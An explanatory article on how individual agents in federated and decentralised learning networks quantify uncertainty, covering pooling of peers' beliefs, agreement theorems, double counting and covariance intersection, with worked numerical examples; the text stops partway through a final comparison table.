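# How individual agents quantify their own uncertainty in decentralised learning systems

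## What does it mean for an agent in a learning network to know its own uncertainty?

In machine learning, a company or laboratory usually copies all the records to its own computers, fits one model to them and measures how often the model errs. Decentralised learning leaves the records where they were created, such as on phones and sensors or in hospitals and firms. Each participant computes something from its own records, shares only the result, and uses what the others share to improve its own estimates. Because patient records are confidential and firms guard their data, this is often the only way to learn from all the records.

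An *agent* is a participant in a learning network. Its *peers* are the other agents whose messages reach it, directly or through others. A *report* is whatever a peer sends, which may be a summary of data, an estimate, a belief in the form of a probability distribution, or the parameters of a model. The agent's estimates and predictions rest partly on data it has never seen. It quantifies its uncertainty by attaching to each estimate or prediction a statement of how far off it may be, such as an interval or a probability. A hospital that predicts a patient's risk with a jointly trained model needs that statement to be right for its own patients.

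### Two ways to connect the agents

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) describes two layouts. In federated learning, a central server picks a group of agents and sends them the current model. Each agent adjusts the model on its own data and returns the adjustment, and the server combines the adjustments into a new model and starts the next round. The server never sees the raw data. The agents may be up to ten billion phones, or between two and a hundred organisations such as hospitals and banks. A hospital can take part in every round and keep a record of earlier ones, but a phone will probably take part only once in a given task, so it has little history to judge the other agents by.

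The other layout has no server. The agents form a graph whose links are communication channels, and each agent exchanges messages only with its neighbours. In a typical round, every agent adjusts its model on its own data and then averages its parameters with its neighbours'. No single official model exists at any moment. The agents' models differ at first and grow more similar over many rounds.

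An agent's position in the network limits what it can know at a given time. Suppose three agents, A, B and C, are connected in a row and each makes a new observation every round. After the second round, C can have information about both of B's observations but only A's first, because A's second has two links to cross. *A Fundamental Limit in Decentralized Decision-Making* (Carpentiero, Scala and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that an agent's latest information from another agent *m* + 1 links away is *m* rounds old.

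### Four laboratories and a lake

Suppose four laboratories measure the level of a pollutant in a lake. Each takes 25 independent measurements, whose noise has a standard deviation of 10. The average of *n* such measurements has a standard error, its typical distance from the truth, of 10/√*n*. One laboratory alone has a standard error of 2, and its 95% interval is its average ± 1.96 × 2, or ±3.92. All 100 measurements together give a standard error of 1 and an interval of ±1.96. The laboratories can compute the combined average by sharing only their own averages, because the mean of the four averages equals the mean of all 100 measurements.

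The shorter interval is for the level in the lake as a whole, a quantity common to all four laboratories. A laboratory may care more about the level in its own bay, which can differ from the level elsewhere, or about its next measurement.

| Question for one laboratory | 95% interval from its own 25 measurements | 95% interval from all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| What is the level, if it is the same everywhere? | ±3.92 | ±1.96 |
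| What is the level in its own bay, if bays may differ? | ±3.92 | depends on how much they differ |
| What will its next measurement read, if the level is the same everywhere? | ±20.0 | ±19.7 |

The last row changes so little because the next measurement has its own noise. Its uncertainty combines that noise with the uncertainty about the level, giving √(10² + 2²) ≈ 10.2 for one laboratory and √(10² + 1²) ≈ 10.05 for four. No amount of data can bring the interval below ±19.6. In more complex problems, peers' data can improve predictions more because they may show which features of a case predict its outcome, but some noise usually remains.

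### Where the uncertainty comes from

In *A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI*, Jordan (2025) separates three reasons why an agent may lack information it needs. In his account, statistics has mostly studied sampling, in which the data at hand are only part of the data that would be useful. Economics has studied information asymmetry, in which another agent holds private knowledge and may reveal or conceal it to suit its own ends. Computer science has contributed tools for tracking provenance, the "when, where, and who" of data collection. Data from the past, from a distant place or from a different source should raise an agent's uncertainty.

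Only sampling error shrinks reliably with more data, and it shrinks slowly, since an agent needs four times as many measurements to halve it.

More measurements do not correct an error in the model. If all four laboratories use an instrument that reads 3 units too high, their 100 measurements give an interval of ±1.96 around a value that is 3 too high. A million measurements would give ±0.02 around the same wrong value, and nothing in the data would reveal the fault. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) includes measurement error, omitted variables, and shifts between the data and the cases to which a model is later applied among the sources of uncertainty that concern statisticians. Machine learning researchers often divide uncertainty into aleatoric (noise that would remain however much one learned) and epistemic (ignorance that more knowledge would remove). The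 paper argues that some sources fit neither category neatly.

Unfinished communication adds an error that the agents can reduce by exchanging more messages. The delay hardly affects estimates in the long run. An agent that lacks the latest 3 of 10,000 measurements has a standard error about 0.015% larger than it would with all of them. Carpentiero and colleagues proved that the delay has a lasting effect on decisions. When agents must choose between a few hypotheses, such as whether the pollutant is at a safe or a dangerous level, the probability of a wrong choice falls exponentially with the number of observations. A fixed number of missing observations therefore multiplies that probability by a roughly fixed factor, however long the process runs. Even the best possible decentralised rule has this disadvantage against a centre that sees everything at once. An agent's error probability can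 fall at the same exponential rate as the centre's and still stay a hundred times larger. Both go to zero, so every agent eventually chooses correctly, but an agent that reports the centre's error probability as its own overstates its certainty.

An agent's doubt about whether its peers' data are relevant to its own bay is Jordan's provenance problem. With more data from the same peers, the agent learns more about their bays but not how those bays relate to its own. It can reduce this doubt by collecting more local data to compare with the peers' reports, or by getting reports from many different peers to learn how much agents tend to vary.

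The last kind of uncertainty is whether peers' reports are true. Collecting more reports reduces it least, because a faulty or dishonest peer can send a thousand false reports as easily as one. Where peers have reasons to mislead, Jordan argues that sampling alone does not remove this uncertainty and calls for economic mechanisms, such as contracts, that make honest reporting worthwhile.

### Credible intervals and confidence intervals

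Bayesian and frequentist statistics attach different meanings to a "95%" interval. A Bayesian agent starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution over the unknown value before it sees the data. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the data to give the *posterior*, the updated distribution. A 95% *credible interval* is a range that holds 95% of the posterior probability, so the value lies in that range with probability 95%, given the data, the prior and the model of the noise.

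A *confidence interval*, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman introduced, uses no prior. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure whose intervals, over many repeated samples, contain the true value 95% of the time, whatever that value is. This rate, called *coverage*, describes the procedure and need not describe the one interval that the agent now holds. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with a deliberately silly procedure that uses two observations. If the first is larger than the second, the interval contains every number; otherwise it contains none. The procedure covers the true value half the time, so it is a valid 50% procedure, yet anyone who looks at the result knows for certain whether it contains the true value.

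For the laboratories, the two kinds of interval are nearly the same. A laboratory with an average of 52 reports a 95% confidence interval of 48.08 to 55.92. Following the statistician Leonard Savage, *The Bayesian lens and Bayesian blinkers* (Stephens, 2023) explains that such an interval is also approximately a 95% credible interval if the prior is *diffuse*, meaning that it varies by at most a few per cent within five standard errors of the estimate (here, between 42 and 62) and is never enormously larger outside that range.

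With an informative prior, credible and confidence intervals differ. Suppose the laboratory's prior is centred on 50 with a standard deviation of 2. The posterior is then centred on 51, halfway between the prior mean and the data, and the 95% credible interval narrows to ±2.77. If the prior is sound, the laboratory has gained precision with no drawback. But if the true level is 56, three prior standard deviations from the prior's centre, intervals made this way contain the truth only about 41% of the time. This is a practical problem in a network because an agent's prior often consists of what its peers reported earlier, and the agent then treats their mistakes as knowledge when it computes its interval.

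The width of a confidence interval can also mislead an agent that combines reports. Morey and colleagues imagine a senior researcher and a student who randomly split the data of 50 participants and analyse 25 each. The student gets 52 ± 2 and the senior researcher 53 ± 4, so the student proposes giving her own estimate more weight. Weighting each estimate by the inverse square of its interval's width would give 52.2, but the full data set gives 52.5, the plain average of the two estimates. Both halves come from the same population, and the student's interval is narrower only because her half happened to vary less. Unequal weights would be right if the two sets of measurements differed in precision, but an agent that receives only intervals from its peers cannot easily tell whether they do.

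### A guarantee for the network and a guarantee for one member

Suppose now that the level in one laboratory's bay is 4 units higher than in the other three, whose levels are equal. The average of all 100 measurements estimates the average level of the four bays, and its ±1.96 interval contains that value 95% of the time. But the interval contains the level in the unusual bay only about 15% of the time, and the level in each of the others about 83% of the time. The laboratory in the unusual bay could compare its own average with that of the other 75 measurements, but the standard error of the difference is 2.3, so a standard test at the 5% level would miss the gap about 60% of the time.

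Predictions raise the same problem, and the relevant property is *calibration*. A forecaster is well calibrated if events it gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Calibration alone does not make forecasts useful, since a hospital that gives every patient the average risk is calibrated but cannot tell one patient from another. Calibration is always relative to a population of cases. *Validation of 30-Day Pediatric Hospital Readmission Risk Prediction Models* tested three models of the risk that a child returns to hospital within 30 days. One model was adequately calibrated at 3 of 47 other children's hospitals, and the other two at 9 each. A model could underestimate the risk at some hospitals and overestimate it at others.

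For prediction sets, a guarantee across a network usually concerns *mixture coverage*, the coverage for a case drawn from the blend of all agents' data. But each agent needs *per-agent coverage*, the coverage for its own cases. Mixture coverage is a weighted average of per-agent coverage, so it can hide poor coverage at some agents. *Conformalized Neural Networks for Federated Uncertainty Quantification under Dual Heterogeneity* (Nguyen, Wang and Ku, 2026) gives a simple example in which one agent has 100% coverage and another has 90%, for an average of 95%. Since no agent's coverage can exceed 100%, an agent that makes up a share *w* of the blend can have coverage as low as 1 − 0.05/*w* while the average stays at 95%. One of four equal agents could therefore have 80% coverage, and one of twenty could have 0%.

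An uncertainty guarantee can hold on average across a network and still fail for individual members. Conformal prediction builds prediction sets from a model's errors on held-out cases, and *When Average Calibration Fails* (2026) applied a related method to 1,251 brain tumour scans from 20 institutions. A single threshold for the whole network met its target on average but failed at 8 of the 20 institutions. The results also depended on how the institutions were weighted. Weighting them by number of patients favours reliability for the average patient, while equal weights favour reliability for the average institution, and the two differed on these scans. *Efficient Federated Conformal Prediction with Group-Conditional Guarantee* (2026) treats the choice of weights as part of deciding whom a system is meant to serve. A member that did not choose the weights may have a guarantee designed around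 other members' cases.

The benefits of joining a network are also averages. In *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample of 21 hospitals*, a jointly trained model ranked patients by risk better, on average, than the models that hospitals trained alone, but at most hospitals the confidence interval for the improvement included zero.

Centralised methods begin with a single data set and measure error over the population behind it, so they do not fill this gap. They don't need to account for reports that arrive late or come from a different population, or usually for peers with an interest in the result. The European Research Council funds OCEAN (On Intelligence and Networks), a project that addresses these problems together. CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, lists "uncertainty quantification at the agent's level" among the project's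 aims. École Polytechnique's *Towards a new paradigm in artificial intelligence* (2022) puts the funding at €10 million over six years and names four leaders: Éric Moulines, Michael Jordan, Christian Robert and Gareth Roberts. It lists uncertainty about results among the shortcomings of federated learning, along with free-riders who take without contributing good data and users who try to bias the algorithm in their favour. The project's first report, CORDIS's *On intelligenCE And Networks*, covers March 2023 to August 2024. It describes a mainly Bayesian approach to uncertainty, with work on Bayesian methods for distributed data and on the bias that differences between agents cause in federated learning.

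## What should a rational agent infer from another agent's stated belief?

A peer's stated belief is evidence about the peer's data, and the strength of that evidence depends on what the agent knows about the peer. In the simplest case, two of the laboratories exchange one honest message. Both start from the earlier informative prior, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 2, and each knows that the other does. The first laboratory's measurements again average 52, which gives it a posterior with a mean of 51 and a variance of 2. The second laboratory's 25 measurements average 56, and it reports a posterior with a mean of 53 and a variance of 2.

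The first laboratory can work out the second laboratory's average and standard error from this report. For normally distributed noise, Bayes' rule adds *precisions* (one divided by the variance), and the posterior mean is the precision-weighted average of the prior mean and the data mean. The report has a precision of 1/2. The shared prior accounts for 1/4, so the second laboratory's data must supply the other 1/4, which means a standard error of 2. The average of those data, *x*, must satisfy 53 × 1/2 = 50 × 1/4 + *x* × 1/4, so *x* is 56. The first laboratory can now update to 52.7 ± 2.26, as if it had received all 25 readings.

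The agent has to remove the shared prior from its peer's reported posterior before combining that report with its own belief. If it treated the peer's posterior as fresh data, it would count the prior twice and get 52.0 ± 1.96, which is too close to the prior mean of 50 and too narrow.

Suppose that the second laboratory sends only the number 53, and the first does not know how many measurements the second took. The report is equally consistent with 10 measurements averaging 60.5 and 100 averaging 53.75. The first laboratory's updated estimate would be about 52.6 ± 2.53 with 10 measurements and 52.8 ± 1.60 with 100. A point estimate alone therefore lets an agent update its own estimate approximately, but not determine how uncertain it should be.

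A mean and a variance can replace the data here because the noise is normal and both laboratories know its size. In other models the peer may have to send its whole posterior distribution, which the agent divides by the prior to recover what the data contributed. The two sets of measurements must also be independent given the level. The report replaces the data only for questions about the level. Someone with the raw readings might notice that the instrument drifted during the day, which the mean and variance would not show.

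### Two reports of 70%

Independence is the hardest of these conditions to check. Suppose two agents want to know whether the level is above a safety limit. Both start from 50%, and each reports 70% after examining some evidence.

A probability of 70% is odds of 7 to 3. Since each agent started from even odds, its evidence must be 7/3 times as probable if the level is above the limit as if it is below, and this number is the *likelihood ratio* of the evidence. If the two agents have independent evidence, the ratios multiply to 49/9, and the combined probability is 49/58, or 84.5%. If both agents read the same test result, the second report adds nothing and the probability stays at 70%. The agents see the same two numbers in both cases, so they need to know where the evidence came from to determine which answer is right.

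An agent that does not know whether another agent's belief rests on the same evidence as its own can assign a probability to each possibility. A review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* on the online forum LessWrong gives an example. A coin favours either heads or tails, landing on its favoured side 90% of the time. Someone flips it twice, and two people each see one of the flips, chosen at random, without knowing which flip the other saw. Both see heads, so each is 90% sure that the coin favours heads. On hearing each other's probability, both should move to about 94%. If they knew they had seen the same flip, they should stay at 90%, and if they knew they had seen different flips, they should move to about 99%.

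If the coin lands on its favoured side only 70% of the time, the same calculation gives 75.3%. This is less than halfway from 70% to 84.5% because matching reports are also evidence of a shared source. People who saw the same flip always match, while people who saw different flips match only 58% of the time, so hearing the same number from a peer raises the probability of a shared source from 50% to 63%.

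### Treating an opinion as data

A more general approach is to treat the report itself as an observation and ask how probable it would be under each hypothesis. The decision analyst Peter Morris developed this idea in the 1970s, and Morris (1974), in *Decision Analysis Expert Use*, presented it as the first theory of using experts that was wholly consistent with the Bayesian view of probability. The review article *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* uses the name "supra Bayesian" for such procedures. For a yes-or-no question, the agent computes:

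new odds = current odds × P(report, if yes, given own evidence) / P(report, if no, given own evidence)

The agent needs to know how its peer's reports relate to the truth, which it can learn from past cases. It does not need to share a prior with the peer or know how the peer reasons. Suppose the peer reported a 70% chance of being unsafe in 14 of 100 cases that turned out to be unsafe and in 6 of 100 that turned out to be safe. The ratio is 7/3, so the agent can take the peer's 70% at face value. If the counts were 12 and 8, the ratio would be 1.5, and the agent should treat the peer's 70% as it would a 60% from a well-calibrated peer. An agent that was already at 70% on independent evidence should then move to 77.8%, rather than the 84.5% it would reach by taking the report at face value.

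Morris (1977) derived a shortcut for a single calibrated expert, in which the decision maker multiplies the expert's probability distribution by its own prior and rescales the result to sum to one. *Calibration and the Aggregation of Probabilities* criticises this approach for giving the decision maker no way to express how far its own assessment and the expert's depend on each other. The formula above accounts for this dependence through the words "given own evidence". If the peer read the same test result as the agent, the agent could have predicted the report, so the ratio is 1 and the agent stays at 70%.

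The objection is strong for learning networks, where peers often draw on the same sources. A peer's track record shows how accurate the peer is on its own. To learn how much the peer adds, the agent also needs to know how often the two of them make the same mistakes.

### Linear and logarithmic pooling

An agent that cannot specify these probabilities can combine the reported beliefs with a fixed formula. *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) surveys the theory behind such formulas, two of which are especially common. Let *p*₁(θ), …, *p*ₙ(θ) be the probabilities that *n* agents give to a possible answer θ, and let *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ be weights that add up to 1.

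- Linear pool: *p*(θ) = *w*₁ *p*₁(θ) + … + *w*ₙ *p*ₙ(θ)
- Logarithmic pool: *p*(θ) is proportional to *p*₁(θ)^*w*₁ × … × *p*ₙ(θ)^*w*ₙ

The linear pool takes a weighted average of probabilities. For a yes-or-no question, the logarithmic pool takes a weighted average of the logarithms of the odds. The table compares both pools, with equal weights, to Bayes' rule for two agents with independent evidence and a shared prior of 50%.

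| Two reports | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool | Bayes' rule, independent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 70% | 70% | 70% | 84.5% |
| 70% and 95% | 82.5% | 86.9% | 97.8% |
| 70% and 30% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% and 0% | 35% | 0% | 0% |

Linear and logarithmic pools whose weights sum to 1 both combine two reports of 70% into 70%, as if the agents had seen the same evidence. Bayes' rule for independent evidence resembles the logarithmic pool, but it gives each of the *n* agents' reports a weight of 1 and then divides by the shared prior *n* − 1 times. The total weight in a logarithmic pool therefore depends on how much of the evidence the agents are assumed to share, from 1 if they share all of it to *n* if they share none.

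The last row shows that one agent who reports 0% can force a logarithmic pool to 0%, whatever the others report. A linear pool limits the damage if that report is a mistake, but it also dilutes the report if the agent has proof.

The pools also treat disagreement differently. If two laboratories report averages of 52 and 56, each with a standard error of 2 and a diffuse prior, all three methods centre the combined belief on 54. Its standard deviation is 2.83 in the linear pool, 2 in the logarithmic pool and 1.41 under Bayes' rule for independent data. If the averages were 52 and 92, the linear pool's standard deviation would grow to about 20, while the other two would not change. The extra width is useful if the laboratories may be measuring different things, but otherwise it makes the combined belief needlessly imprecise.

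The logarithmic pool has an advantage when new public evidence arrives, because it gives the same answer whether the agents update before or after they pool, while the linear pool can give different answers. If two agents at 10% and 90% both see evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9, they move to 50% and 98.8%, and the linear pool gives 74.4%. If they pool first, the linear pool gives 50%, and the evidence then raises it to 90%.

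A plain average of forecasts is often hard to beat in practice. Clemen (1989) reviewed the research in *Combining forecasts* and concluded that combining forecasts can improve accuracy substantially, and that simple methods often do reasonably well compared with complex ones. But an accurate combined forecast can still come with the wrong uncertainty interval. In the laboratory example, the three methods give the same estimate but very different uncertainties.

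### When two agents must agree

Agents can learn more by replying to each other repeatedly than from a single exchange. In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that two Bayesian agents with a common prior cannot "agree to disagree", meaning that if their probabilities for an event are *common knowledge*, those probabilities must be equal. A fact is common knowledge when both agents know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

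The proof starts from *C*, everything that is common knowledge between the agents, including the fact that the first assigns the event probability *q*₁ and the second assigns it *q*₂. Given *C*, the first agent might have made any of several private observations, but each would have led it to *q*₁. The probability of the event given *C* is an average over these observations, so it is also *q*₁. The same argument for the second agent gives *q*₂. The agents share a prior, so these are the same probability, and *q*₁ equals *q*₂.

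Common knowledge is a demanding condition, but agents can reach it by talking. *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) proved that two agents with a common prior and finitely many possible observations will agree after a finite number of steps if they take turns announcing their current probabilities. Each announcement rules out the observations that would have produced a different number, so an agent can learn something even when its peer repeats itself. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) gives an example in which the agents alternately announce 25% four times and then both settle on 75%. Each repetition rules out some situations in which the speaker would have announced 0% or 100%.

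Almost any finite exchange of probabilities could provably begin a rational dialogue. The only restriction is that when one agent announces 0% or 100%, the other must agree at once. So an outsider who sees only the numbers usually can't tell whether the agents are reasoning well.

Agents can agree without having used all their information. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two random bits. Alice sees one, Bob sees the other, and they want to know whether the bits differ. Each says 50%, so they agree immediately, although their combined information would give them the exact answer. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that such cases are rare in a mathematical sense, because with probability 1 a single exchange of beliefs leads to the same result as sharing the data. But this depends on exact reports. In an example from the LessWrong review,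 two people each roll a die and estimate the probability that the rolls match. With fair dice, both always say one in six and learn nothing from each other. If the faces have slightly different probabilities, from 16.4% to 17.0%, each report reveals the roll. But if the two people rounded to whole percentages, at least four of the six faces would produce the same report of 17%.

*Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) proves that agents close to agreement are also close to the belief they would hold after sharing everything, provided that their pieces of information are *substitutes*, meaning that each is worth less the more the agents already have. Repeated noisy measurements of one pollutant level are substitutes. Two bits that are each worthless alone but decisive together are not.

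Later work relaxes the demand for perfect rationality and perfect knowledge. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces Bayesian reasoning with a calibration condition. For each pair of numbers that a peer and then an agent might give, the agent's predictions must be right on average over the cases where that pair occurred. Two such agents come within ε of each other on all but a fraction δ of occasions after at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds, however much information they hold. With ε and δ both at 0.1, the worst case is 1,000 rounds.

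Common knowledge can also be approximate. *Common p-belief* replaces "know" in the definition of common knowledge with "believe with probability at least *p*". According to *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures* (2025), earlier theorists proved that if agents with a common prior have common *p*-belief of each other's probabilities, these differ by at most 1 − *p*, or 5 percentage points when *p* is 95%. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian, 2026) proves similar limits for a different measure of near-common knowledge, which also covers continuous quantities and noisy messages.

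The common prior is harder to give up. Suppose one agent has a prior of 50% and another has a prior of 80%, each knows the other's prior, and both report 70% after seeing independent evidence. The second agent's evidence lowered its probability, with a likelihood ratio of 7/12. The first agent should therefore move down from 70% to 57.6%, and the second should move up to 84.5%. Both have now taken all the evidence into account, but they still disagree because their priors differ. If the first agent had wrongly assumed that its peer also started at 50%, it would have moved up to 84.5%, treating evidence against the claim as evidence for it.

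Collina and colleagues consider it implausible that agents share a correct prior. Engineers can give a group of software agents a common prior, but hospitals and firms have different histories. An agent that receives their beliefs would need to know their priors or learn from past cases how their reports relate to the truth.

### Why exact reasoning on a network is hard

With more than two agents, a peer's report may already include evidence from others. Suppose agent A listens to B and C, while B listens to D and E, and C listens to E and F. Everyone starts from 50%, and only D, E and F have their own evidence, each an independent clue that either multiplies or divides the odds by 7/3. B reports 84.5%, so D and E must both have favourable clues. C reports 50%, so E and F must have opposite ones. Since E's clue is favourable, F's is not, and the three clues together give 70%. If A multiplied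 the odds in the two reports, it would count E's clue twice and arrive at 84.5%.

A could solve this puzzle because it knew who listened to whom and what kinds of clue each agent could have. *Bayesian Decision Making in Groups is Hard* (Hązła, Jadbabaie and colleagues, 2017) describes a general method for larger networks. The agent lists every combination of private clues the network might hold, works out what each peer would have announced under each combination, and rules out those that do not fit what it heard. The proven limit on the running time grows exponentially with the number of agents. With two possible clues per agent, each additional agent multiplies this limit by about four.

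They also proved that the problem is NP-hard, so an efficient method for every network would also solve thousands of other problems that most computer scientists believe have no efficient solution. One of these is the vertex cover problem, which asks how few points of a graph are enough to touch every link. The proof turns any such graph into a network of agents. An agent with a private clue sits at each point, and a relay on each link announces "yes" if at least one of the two agents at its ends has a favourable clue. A final agent hears only the relays, which all announce "yes", so it can infer that the points with favourable clues touch every link. Its correct belief then depends on whether a much smaller set of points could also touch every link, which is the hard problem.

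Even approximating the final agent's belief is hard in the worst case. Hązła and colleagues chose the clues so that this agent should be almost certain of one answer if a small set exists and almost certain of the opposite if it doesn't. An efficient method that put the agent's belief on the correct side of 50% would therefore solve the hard problem too. The problem is hard whether agents announce their best guesses or their full beliefs, and it becomes hard after only two rounds of messages. *Reasoning in Bayesian Opinion Exchange Networks Is PSPACE-Hard* (Hązła, Jadbabaie and colleagues, 2018) strengthened the result for agents that announce best guesses, showing that the problem is at least as hard as any that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time.

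These are worst-case results. They depend on specially built networks and on combinations of clues that arise with exponentially small probability, so typical networks may be much easier. Hązła and colleagues also find that exact reasoning is efficient in trees, where each piece of evidence reaches an agent by a single route. It is efficient too in networks where every agent directly hears everyone its peers hear, if the agents choose their announcements from a limited set. The same is true when the clues are normally distributed and agents announce their full beliefs, as the four laboratories could. Even then, an agent must know the layout of the network and how the others reason, and a phone or a hospital in a large system rarely knows either.

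Practical systems therefore use approximations. In a common design, each agent keeps only its neighbours' latest beliefs, pools them with a fixed formula, and then applies Bayes' rule to its own new data. Oukaci, Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides (2026) proved in *Non-Bayesian Social Learning with Heterogeneous and Time-Varying Aggregation Rules* that agents using many different pooling formulas, including the linear and logarithmic ones, still converge on the truth under certain conditions. But each agent treats its neighbours' latest beliefs as a summary of everything they have heard, so it can give too much weight to evidence that reaches it by several routes.

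## Why do agents that keep exchanging beliefs become too sure?

Agents that keep exchanging beliefs become too sure because a peer's reply often contains evidence the agent itself supplied. If the agent treats the reply as new, it counts its own data again, an error known as *double counting*. Forsling, Sjanic and colleagues call it "data incest" in *Decentralized Data Fusion*.

Laboratories A and B again have diffuse priors and independent averages of 52 and 56, each with a variance of 4. A sends its estimate to B, which correctly combines the two averages into 54 with a variance of 2. B then sends this result back to A.

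A now has its own estimate, with a variance of 4, and B's reply, with a variance of 2. If A treats them as independent, it adds the precisions 1/4 and 1/2 and reports a variance of 1.33. It weights its own 52 by 1/3 and B's 54 by 2/3, which gives 53.3. But half of B's 54 came from A's data, so A's measurements have a total weight of 2/3 and B's have 1/3. The true variance is (2/3)² × 4 + (1/3)² × 4 = 2.22. A reports a 95% interval of ±2.26, but intervals made this way contain the true level only about 87% of the time. A should have adopted B's 54 ± 2.77, which already included A's data.

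The error grows if A and B continue to take turns, each fusing the other's latest message with its own latest estimate.

| Messages sent so far | Claimed variance | True variance | Coverage of the "95%" interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 95% |
| 2 | 1.33 | 2.22 | 87% |
| 3 | 0.80 | 2.08 | 78% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 2.13 | 66% |
| 6 | 0.19 | 2.11 | 44% |
| 10 | 0.03 | 2.11 | 18% |

The claimed variance falls towards zero, but the true variance cannot fall below 2 because the two laboratories have only 50 measurements between them. Larger groups become too sure faster. If all four laboratories broadcast their estimates to each other, the first round gives the correct variance of 1. If they keep broadcasting and fusing the results, the claimed variance falls to 0.25 after the second round and 0.06 after the third, and coverage drops to 67% and then 38%. The estimate stays the same throughout,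 so the laboratories agree perfectly and see no sign of a problem.

A's data can also return by a longer route, through agents that A never talks to. Leonardos and Daniilidis (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Robust Fusion and Kalman Filtering Under Unknown Correlations*, compare this to a rumour spreading through a social network. They warn that ignoring the overlap can make an estimator diverge. If an agent tracking a changing quantity is too sure of its current estimate, it gives new measurements too little weight, and its estimate can drift further and further from the truth.

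### Combining estimates when the overlap is unknown

In 1997 Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann published a fusion rule that is safe whatever the overlap, called *covariance intersection*. Suppose an agent has two estimates, *x*₁ and *x*₂, with variances *v*₁ and *v*₂, and does not know how their errors are related. It picks a weight *w* between 0 and 1 and computes a new variance *v* and a new estimate *x*:

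1/*v* = *w*/*v*₁ + (1 − *w*)/*v*₂

*x* = *v* × (*w* *x*₁/*v*₁ + (1 − *w*) *x*₂/*v*₂)

Ordinary fusion adds the two precisions in full, while covariance intersection takes their weighted average. For normal distributions this is the logarithmic pool with weights that sum to 1. Forsling, Noack and Hendeby (2024), in *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection*, call an estimator *conservative* if the uncertainty it computes is never smaller than its actual uncertainty. Covariance intersection is conservative for any correlation between the errors. For a single quantity, the proof is short:

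1. The new estimate is *a* *x*₁ + *b* *x*₂, where *a* = *v* *w*/*v*₁ and *b* = *v*(1 − *w*)/*v*₂. These two weights add up to 1, so if both estimates are right on average, the new one is too.
2. Its true variance is *a*²*v*₁ + *b*²*v*₂ + 2*ab* *c*, where *c* is the unknown covariance of the two errors. A covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so the true variance is at most (*a*√*v*₁ + *b*√*v*₂)².
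3. Substituting the values of *a* and *b* turns this limit into *v*² × (*w*/√*v*₁ + (1 − *w*)/√*v*₂)².
4. The square of a weighted average is never larger than the weighted average of the squares. The limit is therefore at most *v*² × (*w*/*v*₁ + (1 − *w*)/*v*₂). The expression in brackets is 1/*v*, so the true variance is at most *v*, which is what the agent claims.

The proof also works if *v*₁ and *v*₂ are only upper limits on the true variances, so an agent can fuse the results of covariance intersection again any number of times without becoming too sure.

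In the example, A has variances of 4 and 2 to combine. With *w* = 1/2 it would claim a variance of 2.67, safely above the true 2.22. It does best to put all the weight on B's reply, which gives the correct answer, 54 ± 2.77. Further messages leave the claimed variance at 2.

The disadvantage of covariance intersection is that it overstates uncertainty when the evidence really is independent. If B had used it on A's first message, B would have combined two variances of 4 into a variance of 4 and reported ±3.92 when ±2.77 was justified. If all four laboratories used it for every message, each would still report ±3.92 after hearing from the other three, twice the width that 100 measurements allow. The textbook chapter *State Estimation* (2026) explains that the method treats all the data as totally correlated and cannot exploit independent information.

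When agents estimate a single quantity, covariance intersection with the best weight just keeps the estimate with the smaller variance. Gustafsson and Hendeby's *Safe Fusion* calls discarding the worse estimate very conservative and presents covariance intersection as a milder alternative, but the two differ only when an agent estimates several quantities at once. In an example by Leonardos and Daniilidis, one estimate has variances of 5 and 5 for two quantities, and another has variances of 3 and 7. Covariance intersection gives 3.79 and 5.79. The total is slightly lower than either estimate's total of 10, but the first variance is higher than the 3 in one of the original estimates. In their second example, an agent with variances of 5 and 5 receives a measurement of the first quantity only. Covariance intersection lowers the first variance to 3 but raises the second to 6, although the agent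 has learned nothing that should make it less sure of the second quantity.

Their alternative chooses the weights that minimise the total variance under the worst possible correlation. It gives variances of 3 and 5 in the first example and 1 and 5 in the second. The guarantee is weaker because it covers the total of the variances but not every combination of the quantities. For example, an agent that used these variances to work out its uncertainty about the sum of two pollutant levels could still be too sure.

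*Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations* (Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues) proved that covariance intersection gives the best possible bound for two estimates whose correlation is completely unknown. An agent with two estimates can therefore get a narrower interval with the same guarantee only if it knows something about their overlap. With three or more estimates, better bounds than covariance intersection may exist.

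### Separating new evidence from old

An agent often does know something, because it can tell the measurements it has just taken from what it heard earlier. *Split covariance intersection* uses this knowledge. Cros, Amblard and colleagues (2024), in *Split Covariance Intersection with Correlated Components for Distributed Estimation*, describe how it divides each estimate's error into a part that may overlap with other agents' errors, with variance *p*, and an independent part, with variance *q*. Covariance intersection amounts to multiplying one variance by 1/*w* and the other by 1/(1 − *w*), then fusing the estimates as if they were independent. The split version inflates only the part that may overlap:

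1/*v* = 1/(*p*₁/*w* + *q*₁) + 1/(*p*₂/(1 − *w*) + *q*₂)

Suppose A and B have agreed on an estimate of 54 with a variance of 2, and each then takes 25 new measurements. Adding these reduces each agent's variance to 1.33, of which 0.89 comes from the shared estimate and 0.44 from the agent's new measurements. They then exchange results and weight them equally.

| Method | Claimed variance | True variance | 95% interval | Actual coverage |
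|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the estimates as independent | 0.67 | 1.11 | ±1.60 | 87% |
| Covariance intersection | 1.33 | 1.11 | ±2.26 | 97% |
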